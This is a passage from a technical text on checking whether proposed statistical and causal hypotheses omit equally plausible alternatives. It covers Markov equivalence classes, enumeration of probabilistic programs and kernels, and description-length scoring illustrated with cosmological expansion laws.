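Three other graphs therefore fit the survey exactly as well as the proposal. A check with a radius of one finds only one of them, A←B→C→D. A larger radius finds the other two but also returns many graphs that fit badly.

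| Radius | Graphs at exactly this distance | Graphs listed in total | Equivalent graphs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 47 | 56 | 2 |
| 3 | 127 | 183 | 3 |
| 4 | 185 | 368 | 3 |
| 5 | 135 | 503 | 3 |
| 6 | 39 | 542 | 3 |

The two graphs that a radius of one misses can change the answer to a practical question. Suppose a health service wants to know whether treating poor sleep would reduce weight gain. In the proposal and in A←B→C→D, it would, because a path of arrows leads from B to D. In the other two graphs, poor sleep affects only stress, so treating it would not affect weight. If the four graphs deserve equal weight and the rest deserve none, the probability that the treatment helps is 50%. The estimator would give 100% using only the proposal, and a check with a radius of one would not change that.

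Causal discovery programs often report the whole class as one result. That is sensible for predicting what a further survey would find, since all the members make the same predictions about it. But they can make different predictions about the effects of a treatment, so treating the class as one hypothesis for those questions would be a false merge, like merging formulas because they fit the data equally well.

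### Listing the whole equivalence class

A program can find the missing members of the class without searching through the poor graphs, by reversing only arrows that can be reversed without leaving the class. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) gives the test for these arrows, which Chickering proved in 1995. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The arrow v→w is reversible exactly when v and w have the same parents, not counting v itself.

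In A→B→C→D, the arrow A→B passes the test because neither variable has any other parent. B→C fails because A is a parent of B but not of C, and C→D fails for the same reason, with B as the extra parent. After the program reverses A→B, B has no parents, so B→C becomes reversible. Reversing B→C then makes C→D reversible. Chickering also proved that a sequence of such single reversals can turn any graph in a class into any other, so a program that tries every allowed reversal on each graph it finds will reach every member.

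This method must store every graph it has found and compare each new one against them. Wienöbst and colleagues avoid the comparisons with an algorithm that outputs each member exactly once. The time between consecutive outputs, called the *delay*, grows only in proportion to the number of variables plus the number of arrows.

The algorithm starts from a summary graph of the class, with an arrow where all the members agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ. For the chain, the summary is A–B–C–D. The program visits the variables one by one, always choosing one with the most neighbours already visited, and points each line from the variable visited earlier to the one visited later. When it has a choice, it tries each alternative unless it would produce the same graph as another. If it starts at B, it can go next to A or C. These are connected only through B, so both choices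 give the same graph and the program tries only one. Each of the four possible starting variables therefore gives one of the four members. In tests on random graphs, Wienöbst and colleagues found this algorithm by far the fastest of the four they compared.

They also prove that every class has an order in which successive graphs differ by at most three arrow reversals, and that for some classes two would not be enough. The fast algorithm does not produce such an order, but a separate algorithm does. It walks through the class one reversal at a time, printing alternate graphs on the way out and the rest on the way back. Its delay can grow with the square of the number of arrows. The gradual order has no computational advantage, but it could help a person reading the list, because little changes from one graph to the next.

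Both approaches can use background knowledge. If the researcher knows that the overeating came before the weight gain, the arrow C→D is fixed and the class shrinks from four graphs to three.

Many Markov equivalence classes are small. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes for up to ten variables. With ten variables, the average class has 3.7 graphs, more than a quarter have only one, and 99% have at most 24. The largest has 10!, or about 3.6 million, because it contains every acyclic graph in which every pair of variables is joined.

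The average is misleading for the graphs that scientists usually propose, because it gives every DAG equal weight and most DAGs have many arrows. Jahn and colleagues prove that for random graphs with few arrows per variable, the expected size of a class grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the same holds for random graphs with hidden common causes or cycles. He, Jia and Yu (2015), in *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, had already found by experiment that growth is roughly exponential for sparse graphs. Jahn and colleagues' proof relies on reversible arrows that have no variable in common. A program can reverse each of these independently, so 20 of them give at least 2²⁰ (about a million) equivalent graphs.

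A program can count the members of a class that is too large to list, and can draw from them at random. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2023) gives a method that counts them in time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of variables, and can then draw each with equal probability. For the check, a few hundred random members would give a good estimate of how often members of the class differ from the proposal about a treatment.

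### What interventions add

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as when a clinic gives randomly chosen people a treatment that makes them sleep well. The variable's usual causes then no longer determine it, so anything that changes in response must be one of its effects. In the idealised, noise-free case that Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz consider, an intervention reveals the direction of every arrow that touches the variable, and the directions of other arrows often follow from these.

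In the survey example, a trial of the sleep treatment has three possible results:

- Overeating changes and stress does not. Only A→B→C→D remains, because an arrow from D to C would create a v-structure at C.
- Overeating and stress both change. Only A←B→C→D remains.
- Stress changes and overeating does not. A←B←C→D and A←B←C←D both remain, and separating them takes another trial.

Intervening on overeating also leaves at most two graphs, while intervening on stress or weight can leave three. One strategy in the same paper is to intervene on the variable whose worst result leaves the fewest graphs. The paper's example is a class of ten graphs on four variables. Intervening on either of two variables could leave six graphs, while intervening on either of the others would leave at most three. The researchers ran such strategies on sparse graphs with up to 500 variables, and the largest graphs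 took 10 to 15 minutes on a desktop computer.

A short list of candidates can lead a researcher to draw the wrong conclusion from a good experiment. A check with a radius of one would leave the researcher with two equally good graphs, which differ only in the direction of the arrow between stress and sleep. If a trial then reduced stress and sleep did not improve, the result would fit A←B→C→D and both of the graphs that the check missed. Unaware of those two, the researcher would accept A←B→C→D and recommend treating sleep to prevent weight gain, which would fail if either of the missed graphs were correct.

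### One edit can change many predictions

The number of edits is also a poor guide to how much a variant matters. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables, in which X₁ affects X₂ and both affect Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. There are 20 questions of the form "what happens to this variable if we intervene on that one?" Adding an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ to the true graph is one edit, and it leaves all 20 answers correct, because with enough data the extra arrow turns out to have no effect. Reversing the arrow between X₁ and X₂ is also one edit, but it can make eight answers wrong.

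They prove that a single edit can make at most 2(p − 1) answers wrong for p variables, which is eight for five variables. They call the number of wrong answers the *structural intervention distance*. Unlike the structural Hamming distance, it depends on which of the two graphs is the true one.

Wahl and Runge make a similar point with a long chain of variables. Reversing one arrow in the middle makes two arrows point at the same variable, so the variables to its left become unrelated to those to its right. In a chain of 100, this changes the arrow between one pair out of 4,950 and can make about 2,450 pairs unrelated.

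These results suggest using edits only to list the variants. Once the program has scored the variants for fit, it can rank those that fit well by how many answers they would change, because omitting a graph that fits well matters little if it changes no answer that anybody needs.

### When the generator chooses the centre

The generator's proposals determine which other graphs a radius search examines. In the survey example, the generator proposed A→B→C→D, so a search of radius two misses A←B←C←D. If it had proposed A←B→C→D, which fits equally well, the same search would have found every member of the class.

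In a chain of ten variables, the graph with all the arrows reversed is nine edits away from the original and fits the data exactly as well. A model that always puts stress at the start of the chain would leave out the reversed graph by accident. A generator could also leave it out on purpose without proposing anything implausible.

A larger radius takes in more distant graphs, but the number to check rises steeply. For ten variables, there are at most 90 graphs within one edit, 4,050 within two, about 118,000 within three and 2.5 million within four. Even a radius of four falls well short of the reversed ten-variable chain, and two ten-variable graphs can be up to 45 edits apart.

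Listing equivalence classes is more efficient than a plain radius search. The program can first replace each proposal with its whole class and then list the one-edit neighbours of every member. For the four-variable chain, this gives the three other members and 29 further graphs, or 32 in all. A plain radius search has to list 183 graphs to find the same three members. Listing classes also reduces the generator's influence, because the program examines the same set of graphs whichever member of the class the generator proposes, although the generator still chooses the class. For large sparse graphs, the program may have to sample the members instead of listing them.

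Each extra proposal used as a centre adds only its own neighbourhood to the search. Five proposals on ten variables have at most 450 one-edit neighbours between them. The benefit depends on where the proposals come from. Five from the same generator can be close together, and a second generator with similar training may omit the same graphs.

The checker can avoid this dependence by choosing some starting points at random. Jahn and colleagues describe a simple method that includes each possible arrow with a fixed probability and starts again if the result contains a loop. A probability of one half makes every DAG equally likely, but most of the resulting graphs have many arrows, so a lower value is usually better. The method rejects too many graphs when there are many variables, but faster sampling methods exist.

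A random graph will rarely be close to a good one, and most of its one-edit neighbours will fit badly too. The program therefore has to improve each starting graph, for instance by repeatedly moving to the best-scoring neighbour until no neighbour scores better. Each step requires scoring all the current graph's neighbours, and the search can stop at a graph that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The checker should draw the starting points after the generator has submitted its proposals, so that the proposals cannot be tailored to them.

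The remaining remedy is full enumeration. Because all graphs in a class fit equally well, a program could score just one from each. Gillispie and Perlman counted 11 classes for three variables, 185 for four, 8,782 for five and 1,067,825 for six. As the number of variables grows, the reduction in graphs to score approaches a factor of about 3.7, which is too small to let a program handle even one more variable.

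Their program finished eight variables in under three minutes on a minicomputer from the mid-1990s, nine in almost seven hours, and ten in about 2,250 hours. The check would take longer on the same machine. Because the program only had to count, it could generate each pattern of connections once, without names on the variables, and multiply the result by the number of ways to assign the names. The check has to score each assignment separately, because each name refers to a particular column of data, so stress causing poor sleep and poor sleep causing stress are different hypotheses.

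A program can score all 3.8 million graphs on six variables, so there is little reason to search locally with six or fewer. Seven variables give 1.1 billion graphs, which is still feasible if scoring is fast. With more than seven, the most efficient approach is to list or sample each proposal's class, add the one-edit neighbours, and use the remaining computing time to search from random starting points.

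## Probabilistic programs: varying the parts of a statistical model

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how strongly or with how much random variation. A *probabilistic program* adds those details. It is code that describes, step by step, how the data could have arisen, with a random draw wherever the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose a health authority has monthly records from 12 hospitals showing the number of operations, the number that led to an infection, and how busy the wards were. A generator proposes the program below, where "~" means "is a random draw from".

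```
average ~ normal(-3, 1)
spread  ~ half_normal(1)
effect  ~ normal(0, 1)
for each hospital h:
    level[h] ~ normal(average, spread)
    for each month t:
        shock[h,t] ~ normal(0, 0.3)
        risk[h,t]  = logistic(level[h] + effect * workload[h,t] + shock[h,t])
        infections[h,t] ~ binomial(operations[h,t], risk[h,t])
```

Each hospital has its own level of risk, and the levels cluster around an average. Workload and a random monthly shock raise or lower the level, and the logistic function converts the result into a probability of infection. Running the program forwards produces invented records. In *inference*, software works backwards from the real records to find which values of the unknown quantities could plausibly have produced them.

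Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) point out in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* that probabilistic programming languages come with inference methods that work on any program, so nobody has to write a new fitting procedure for each model. The check also needs such methods because it has to score many variants by the same procedure.

### Why a general-purpose language resists the check

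A general-purpose language allows programs of any length, so the check needs a size limit, as it does for formulas. But even a short program can run forever. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) uses a small language with little more than assignments, while-loops and a random choice between two pieces of code. The halting problem applies even to programs in this language that make no random choices, so no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. With random choices, a program can also have no maximum running time yet stop with probability one, as a loop that repeats until a coin lands heads does. A checker can impose a time limit, but then it cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never stops.

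Also, no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P, "run P, then output 0" is equivalent to "output 0" exactly when P halts, so a procedure that decided equivalence would also decide halting. *Well structured program equivalence is highly undecidable* (2011) shows that the problem remains undecidable even when programs must use structured loops and branches.

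The question is decidable for some restricted languages. *Does a Program Yield the Right Distribution?* (2022) cites one procedure for programs whose variables have finitely many possible values, and another for loop-free programs that compute over finite number systems. The first procedure's running time can grow exponentially with program size, and the second's doubly exponentially. Neither covers the hospital program, whose levels and risks are real numbers.

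Enumeration therefore needs a sublanguage in which every program halts and most duplicates are easy to recognise.

### Templates with slots

The simplest sublanguage is a template that fixes most of the code and leaves a few slots. The hospital program could have four:

- **Likelihood** (how infections arise from the risk): binomial; beta-binomial, which allows the counts to vary more; or zero-inflated binomial, which allows extra months with no recorded infections.
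- **Pooling** (how the hospitals' levels relate): one level for all, a separate and unrelated level for each, or levels that cluster around an average.
- **Noise** (the monthly shocks): normal, or a Student-t distribution, which allows occasional extreme months.
- **Link** (how a level becomes a probability): the logistic curve, or a less symmetrical curve called the complementary log-log.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 programs, which four nested loops can list. Each program has 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 neighbours that differ from it in one slot. Another 13 programs differ in two slots, 12 in three and 4 in all four. Every program halts, because its loops run once for each hospital and month.

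The pooling slot matters if the authority asks how likely a new hospital is to have an unusually high infection risk. The 12 programs with one level for all hospitals assume that the new hospital will have the same level as the others. If the generator proposes only those programs, the estimator will be too confident. Changing the pooling slot would reveal the programs the generator left out.

Filling one slot often adds another. *Multi-Model Probabilistic Programming* (Bernstein, 2022) extends Stan, a popular language for statistical models, to handle this. In one example, the mean of some measurements is either fixed at 0 or estimated, and the standard deviation is either fixed at 1 or estimated. Estimating the standard deviation adds a third slot, for a narrow or a wide prior, so there are 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 programs.

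Two programs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one of the slots they share. To list a program's neighbours, the algorithm swaps one part, keeps the other choices that still apply, and fills any newly opened slots in every possible way. The program that fixes the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 has three neighbours. One estimates the mean, and the other two estimate the standard deviation, one with a narrow prior and one with a wide prior. Bernstein proves that the algorithm finds every neighbour and nothing else.

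Bernstein also applied the method to a published case study of daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988. The case study evaluated nine models, but their parts could be combined into 120. A greedy search started from the first of the nine, scored the current model's neighbours, moved to the best model seen so far, and repeated this until it found no improvement. It scored 47 models and ended at the one chosen in the case study. This supports that choice, but a full check would also have to score the other 73.

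Bernstein suggests another use that is very similar to the check. For each conclusion drawn from a final model, a researcher or outside auditor could test whether the neighbouring models also support it. This would show which single modelling decisions the conclusion depends on. The paper does not carry out this analysis.

A template can still define too many programs to list. One of Bernstein's examples is a regression with 100 variables, in which each variable, pair and triple can be included or left out. That makes 166,750 optional terms and about 10^50,000 programs. Each program has 166,750 neighbours, so even a radius of one gives a long list.

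### Kernel grammars

A composition grammar lets a model grow by combining parts, as the context-free grammar for formulas did, instead of filling a template's fixed set of slots. In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (2013), Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues built such a grammar for *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over curves. A function called the *kernel* specifies how closely related a curve's values are at any two points, which determines whether the curves tend to be smooth, straight or repeating.

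The grammar has four base kernels: squared exponential (SE) for smooth curves, periodic (PER) for repeating patterns, linear (LIN) for straight lines, and rational quadratic (RQ) for smooth variation on several scales. Adding two kernels models the sum of two independent patterns. Multiplying PER by SE gives a repeating pattern that gradually changes over many cycles.

The search scores the base kernels, takes the best one, and tries every possible edit to it. An edit can add a base kernel to any part of the expression, multiply any part by a base kernel, or replace one base kernel with another. With one input variable, a single base kernel has 11 possible edits: four additions, four multiplications and three replacements. The search then moves to the best result and repeats, for up to ten rounds in the paper's time-series experiments. On monthly airline passenger numbers, it found a long-term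 trend, an annual cycle and medium-term deviations.

These edits can reach every expression in the grammar, but each round of the search lists only those around the best kernel, so it can miss a kernel with two parts that improve the score only when both are present. A complete list is feasible for small kernels. With one input variable, there are 4 + 32 + 512 = 548 expressions with up to three base kernels, and only 144 if order and grouping do not matter.

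This search became part of the Automatic Statistician, a system that also describes its results in words. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) explains that this is possible because each base kernel in a product modifies the description in a consistent way. The check could use the same method to report an omitted kernel as a sentence. The version in *The Automatic Statistician* (2015) also has rules for patterns that change at some point in time or only within a certain window.

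### A prior over programs

*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) assigns a probability to each grammar rule, which gives every program a prior probability. The base kernels in its language for time series are constant, white noise, LIN, SE and PER. At each step, each base kernel has a probability of 0.14, addition and multiplication have 0.135 each, and a smooth change from one kernel to another has 0.03. LIN + PER therefore has a prior probability of 0.135 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.0026.

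These probabilities add up to one over the infinite language, so a checker can calculate how much prior probability a size limit leaves out. The table counts different orders and groupings separately and ignores the numerical settings inside each kernel.

| Base kernels | Structures of this size | Share of prior probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 75 | 14.7% | 84.7% |
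| 3 | 2,250 | 6.2% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 84,375 | 3.2% | 94.1% |

A list of 2,330 structures therefore covers about 91% of the prior. The posterior can be quite different, because complicated data can favour large programs. The example program that Saad and colleagues print for the airline data has at least five base kernels, which is more than the table covers.

Saad and colleagues sample programs instead of listing them. Their algorithm replaces a random branch of the current program with a new one generated from the grammar, then accepts or rejects the change, mainly according to how well the new program fits the data. They prove that in the long run it visits programs in proportion to their posterior probability. In the airline example, they drew 60 programs, of which 95% had a linear trend, 95% had a repeating pattern and 22% had a change point.

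The check could use such a sample to estimate m, the share of the posterior that the proposals hold. If the generator had proposed the structures of 42 out of 60 sampled programs, the estimate of m would be 70%, with a standard error of about six points. But a sample can easily miss individual hypotheses. A structure with 1% of the weight has a 55% chance of never appearing in 60 independent draws, even from the exact posterior. A sampler stopped too early can miss much more.

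### Language models that write the programs

Newer systems use a language model to write the programs. In Li and colleagues' system, the model proposes several programs, standard software fits them, and a language model criticises the results in a second call. The best programs and the criticism then go into the next prompt. Li and colleagues see not having to design a restricted language as an advantage, but it is a drawback for the check, because without such a language there is no list to compare the proposals with.

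One of their tests shows how background knowledge can lead a generator to leave out a good model. They gave GPT-4 simulated counts of peregrine falcons, generated by an expert's program. When the prompt described the data, the system chose a standard model of population growth, which could not reproduce an early decline in the counts. Without the description, it chose a polynomial, which fitted much better. The predictive score (higher is better) rose from −179 to −136, compared with −130 for the expert's program. A template with a slot for the shape of the curve would have listed the polynomial in both cases.

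Removing the description did not always help. Without it, on simulated data about deaths after heart surgery in 12 hospitals, the system wrote an ordinary regression where the expert had used a model with related hospital levels, and its score fell from −38 to −64. These are individual cases with a 2023 model, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs.

Later systems also sample programs. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) has a language model write many programs from a description of the problem, then averages their answers, weighting each program by how probable it makes the data. The sampled programs' weights add up to one, so the result is the answer A from the earlier formula, with no weight reserved for programs the language model left out. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that this weighting assumes one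 of the sampled programs is adequate.

Suppose the language model writes a certain program once in a thousand attempts on average. A sample of 100 will miss that program about 90% of the time. If the program makes the data 10,000 times as probable as each of the others does, it should hold about 91% of the posterior, yet the average over the sample will usually leave it out.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) keeps a population of programs, discards those with low weight and generates new candidates from the rest. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model writes the candidate programs and separate software scores them. In *AutoStan* (2026), an agent repeatedly revises a Stan program to improve its predictions. These methods can find good models that no template contains, but they do not list the alternatives within a stated limit.

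A checker could still audit their output by matching each generated program to a template and listing its neighbours. If a program fits no template, the checker should report that it could not examine that program's neighbours.

### Catching duplicates

No method recognises every duplicate, so the check has to combine methods that each catch some. The first is a *normal form*, a fixed way of writing programs that is used in place of the canonical form but may not catch every equivalence. For a template, the normal form is the list of choices. For ordinary code, the check can rename variables in order of appearance and sort any lines whose order does not matter. This misses programs that reach the same distribution by different steps. For example, one program might draw a hospital's level from normal(average, spread), while another might draw z from normal(0, 1) and set the level to average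 + spread × z.

Duvenaud and colleagues multiply out the brackets in kernel expressions, so SE × (RQ + LIN) becomes SE × RQ + SE × LIN. The two expressions are equal once the kernels' settings are fixed. Before fitting, though, the first has one SE with one degree of smoothness, while a program that treats the second as a new kernel can give its two SEs different degrees. Counting the expressions as one would then be a false merge, unless the normal form records that both SEs share the same setting.

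Multiplying out also misses some duplicates. In the language of Saad and colleagues, SE × SE is always another SE, and white noise multiplied by SE is still white noise, so a checker needs a separate rule for each case. When it merges two expressions, it must add their prior probabilities. LIN + PER and PER + LIN each have a prior probability of about 0.0026, so the merged structure should have about 0.0053. In Domke's method, the number of times a program appears in the sample represents its prior probability, so a checker that deletes repeats must keep the count.

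The second method is to run both programs on the same test inputs and compare the outputs. This is harder than for formulas because the outputs are random, so the checker has to compare whole distributions. If one program gives an infection risk of 5% and the other 5.1%, it takes nearly 400,000 runs of each before the difference is twice its standard error. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) notes that Stan programs generally cannot simulate data, so the checker would need a second version of each program that can.

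As with formulas, the choice of test inputs can hide a difference between programs. A binomial and a beta-binomial program with the same average risk give identical results for a single operation, so a checker that tested only single operations could merge them. Their results differ for batches. For ten operations with an average infection risk of 5%, the binomial gives a 1.2% chance of three or more infections. The beta-binomial gives about 3.5% if the risk varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The tests should therefore include the kinds of case that the estimator will be asked about.

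Comparing two programs' outputs can give strong statistical evidence that they are not equivalent, but it can never prove that they are. *Refuting Equivalence in Probabilistic Programs with Conditioning* (2025) deals with proving non-equivalence formally. When the evidence is unclear, the checker should keep both programs and mark them as possible duplicates.

### The cost of scoring each program

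Many of these systems score a program by its *marginal likelihood*, the probability it gives the data after averaging over all possible values of its parameters:

p(data | program) = ∫ p(data | parameters, program) × p(parameters | program) d(parameters).

The averaging takes a lot of computation. Even without the monthly shocks, the hospital program has 15 parameters: an average, a spread, an effect and 12 levels. Trying ten values of each would mean 10¹⁵ combinations, so software has to approximate the integral.

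Duvenaud and colleagues find the best-fitting parameters and apply the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for the number of parameters. This needs only an optimisation for each kernel, but as with formulas, the optimiser can settle on the wrong values, such as twice the true period of a cycle. To reduce this risk, they start from the values already fitted for the previous kernel and randomly restart only the new parameters. *Model Discovery Agent* uses a more thorough method, tempered sequential Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values from the prior, then increases the influence of the data in stages, adjusting the sets each time.

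Evaluating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, according to Saad and colleagues, so doubling the length of a series makes each evaluation take about eight times as long. They avoid integrating over parameter values by including the values in each program and letting the sampler vary them. A checker that lists structures without parameter values still has to average over those values.

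If scoring a program takes ten minutes on one processor core, the 36 hospital programs would take six hours and the 120 birth models 20 hours. The 2,330 kernel structures with up to three base kernels would take 16 days, and allowing a fourth would raise that to about 600 days. For the regression with 166,750 optional terms, scoring the neighbours of a single program would take more than three years. More cores would shorten these times, but a list of programs will usually have to be much shorter than a list of formulas.

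A checker can save time by storing each program's score and reusing it when the program comes up again. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* does something similar when it copies programs unchanged into the next round. As with formulas, a quick first score can shorten the list but may discard a good program, so its cutoff should be loose.

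## Scoring the variants and deciding which omissions matter

Nearly all the hypotheses on a complete list are bad. On the pipe data, only a tenth of the million or so formulas beat a constant. Kronberger and colleagues found that about 1% of all the formulas had less than a third of the constant's error, and about 0.01%, or roughly 100 formulas, came close to the best. A reviewer with the raw list would have to read about 10,000 formulas for each one worth considering.

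The share of good formulas depends on the data. On the galaxy data, many more formulas reach a log-likelihood of about 1,000 (the paper gives the share as both 1% and 10%), and the best reaches 1,013. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that a formula assigns to the data, so a gap of 13 means the best formula makes the data about 440,000 times as probable as a formula at 1,000 does. Only about 100 formulas exceed 1,005.

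### Three tests of a hypothesis

The simplest test is whether a variant fits the observations. A pump rule passes if it matches every day in the log, and a formula for noisy measurements passes if its errors are no larger than the noise would explain. This test is a good first filter but a poor way to rank variants, because a complicated formula can fit the noise. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, generated noisy data from five known formulas and scored every formula with up to eight nodes. Ranking by likelihood alone never put the true formula in the top two.

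The marginal likelihood, which averages the fit over all parameter values, penalises this kind of flexibility, but it depends on the range allowed for each parameter. If the ranges are already wide, doubling them all halves the marginal likelihood once for each parameter. A formula with one parameter loses a factor of 2 and a formula with four loses a factor of 16, although neither fits any worse. In a probabilistic program, the ranges are part of the hypothesis, as in the line "effect ~ normal(0, 1)". But nobody knows what the ranges should be for a hundred thousand formulas.

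One remedy is the *fractional Bayes factor*, which uses a small fraction of the information in the data to set the ranges and the rest to compare the formulas. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues use, each parameter lowers the log marginal likelihood by a quarter of log N, where N is the number of data points. For 1,590 points, this penalty is 1.8 per parameter. It is the same whether a parameter works over a wide range of values or only at one precise setting.

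The third test, *description length*, does take precision into account. It adds the length needed to encode the misfit to the length needed to write down the hypothesis and its parameters, and a lower total is better. Suppose someone sends a colleague a dataset as a formula, its parameter values, and the errors the formula leaves. A good formula shortens the whole message, but one that is too elaborate takes up more space than it saves.

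### Description length term by term

ESR measures description length in *nats*, units of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Bartlett and colleagues give the formula

L = −log(likelihood) + [k log n + Σ log c] + Σ [½ log I + log |θ| − ½ log 3].

- **Misfit** is −log(likelihood), calculated at the best-fitting parameter values.
- **Function cost** is k log n + Σ log c. A formula with k nodes and n different symbols is one of n^k ways to fill the nodes, so identifying it takes log(n^k) = k log n nats. Each c is a whole number that simplification has introduced, such as the 2 in 2x.
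- **Parameter cost** is the last sum, with one term for each parameter θ. Recording θ in steps of size Δ takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for the sign. Larger steps are cheaper, but rounding then worsens the fit. The best compromise is Δ = √(12/I), where I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Substituting this Δ gives the term in the formula.

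Bartlett and colleagues applied the score to the expansion of the universe. The expansion rate H depends on the redshift z, the fraction by which expansion has stretched light on its way to Earth. A higher redshift means an earlier time. The standard law is a form of the Friedmann equation, H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x = 1 + z. The constant θ₀ represents dark energy and the cubic term represents matter.

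On one of the two datasets, the top formula was H² = θ₀x². Written as θ₀ × x × x, it has five nodes and three different symbols, so the function takes 5 log 3 = 5.49 nats to encode. The best value of θ₀ is 3,883. Encoding θ₀ takes 2.53 nats, which corresponds to recording it in steps of about 620. That puts it 6.3 steps from zero, and log 6.3 + log 2 = 2.53. The standard law has nine nodes and four different symbols when x³ is written as x × x × x, so its function takes 9 log 4 = 12.48 nats.

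| Cost in nats | θ₀x² | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Function | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Parameters | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.4 | 23.5 |

The standard law fits slightly better, but its greater complexity outweighs that advantage. Desmond explains that description length, L, is approximately the negative logarithm of a formula's posterior probability, for a prior that favours simple formulas. That probability is therefore proportional to e^(−L), and the gap of 7.12 nats makes θ₀x² about 1,240 times as probable as the standard law.

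### The standard law in 39th place

That result came from 32 *cosmic chronometers*, populations of ageing stars used as clocks to measure the expansion rate at different redshifts. The other dataset contained 1,590 supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. Bartlett and colleagues scored every formula with up to ten nodes on each dataset. The standard law ranked 39th on the chronometers and 37th on the supernovae. Writing x³ with a power operator, which needs fewer nodes, raised it only to 38th and 34th.

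If a generator had proposed only the standard law, the check would have found 38 better-scoring formulas on the chronometer data and 36 on the supernova data. To interpret such a result, it helps to know how the standard law would have ranked if it were true. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by generating 32,000 artificial chronometer measurements from the standard law, with errors of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and calculating how the scores would change with fewer measurements. With errors of 20%, about the same as in the real data, the standard law needed about 1,000 measurements to rank first. With errors of 10% it needed a few hundred, and with errors of 5% or less, ten were enough.

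So we would expect a low rank on 32 measurements even if the standard law is exactly right. When a variant scores better than a proposal, the data have not excluded it as an alternative, but the score alone does not show that the variant is true or that the proposal is false.

The leading formulas score so similarly because they make nearly the same predictions where most of the data lie. The table gives expansion rates, in kilometres per second per megaparsec, calculated from the published supernova fits. The last column is rounded to the nearest 5 because the published parameters are rounded.

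| Formula for H² | Rank | Description length | H at z = 0.5 | H at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ × x^x | 1 | 718.22 | 99 | 380 |
| θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 2 | 719.01 | 97 | 165 |
| θ₀ × θ₁^(−x) | 3 | 719.05 | 97 | 225 |
| θ₀ × x^(x^θ₁) | 4 | 719.13 | 97 | 270 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 37 | 723.13 | 98 | 225 |

It hardly matters which formula is right at a redshift of 0.5, but the top two formulas differ by more than a factor of two at a redshift of 2.

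An estimator that uses weights based on description length can be badly wrong beyond the range of the data, even when the list is complete. Desmond describes a study of how the acceleration of matter in galaxies depends on the gravity of their visible stars and gas. Adding up the weights of all the listed formulas gave a probability close to 1 that the acceleration levels off at a constant where that gravity is very weak. But the same calculation wrongly gave the same answer on artificial data from a formula in which the acceleration falls to zero.

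### Choosing what to report

The user can choose the threshold T based on how much error they will accept. A function that scores T nats worse than the best has e^(−T) times its weight. ESR's list has 134,234 unique functions, so the functions beyond the threshold have a combined weight of at most 134,234 × e^(−T) times that of the best. Keeping this bound below 1% requires a T just above ln(13.4 million), or about 16.4 nats. The program can usually use a smaller T once it has added up the actual weights.

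A threshold chosen for convenience can hide an important omission. A limit of 5 nats keeps every formula at least 1/150 as probable as the best one. This would barely include the standard law on the supernova data, where it is 4.91 nats behind, but would exclude it on the chronometer data, where it is 7.12 nats behind. A generator could then have left out the standard law on the chronometer data without the check reporting it.

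Testing more formulas also makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. If the proposed law is true, the probability that one particular rival, with its parameters fixed in advance, makes the data at least e^c times as probable as the law does is at most e^(−c). ESR fits 119,861 formulas. The probability that at least one of that many such rivals does so is at most 119,861 × e^(−c), which is below 5% when c is at least 14.7. The function penalty makes a similar correction for each formula separately, because a formula that is one of n^k possibilities has to fit k log n nats better to offset its penalty. Fitting the parameters to the data makes a good fit by chance more likely, and the parameter penalty helps to offset that.

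This correction matters when somebody claims that a variant beats the proposal. An omitted hypothesis only has to remain plausible, so requiring a lead of 14.7 nats before reporting a variant would remove almost everything the check is meant to find. Neither of the leading expansion formulas comes close to that lead over the standard law.

The program should next group variants that give similar answers to the question being asked. For a question about the expansion rate at z = 0.5, all five formulas in the table belong in one group. For z = 2, they form four groups, and the standard law shares one with the third-ranked formula. Unlike merging duplicates, grouping keeps every variant and its weight, so the program can regroup them when the question changes. Two formulas should not be grouped just because they fit the existing data equally well, and the same is true of merging duplicates.

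Finally, the report should put first the groups that would change the answer most. If r is an omitted group's weight divided by the total weight of the proposals, the earlier error formula implies that adding the group moves the answer from the proposals, A, towards the group's answer, a, by

r/(1 + r) × (a − A).

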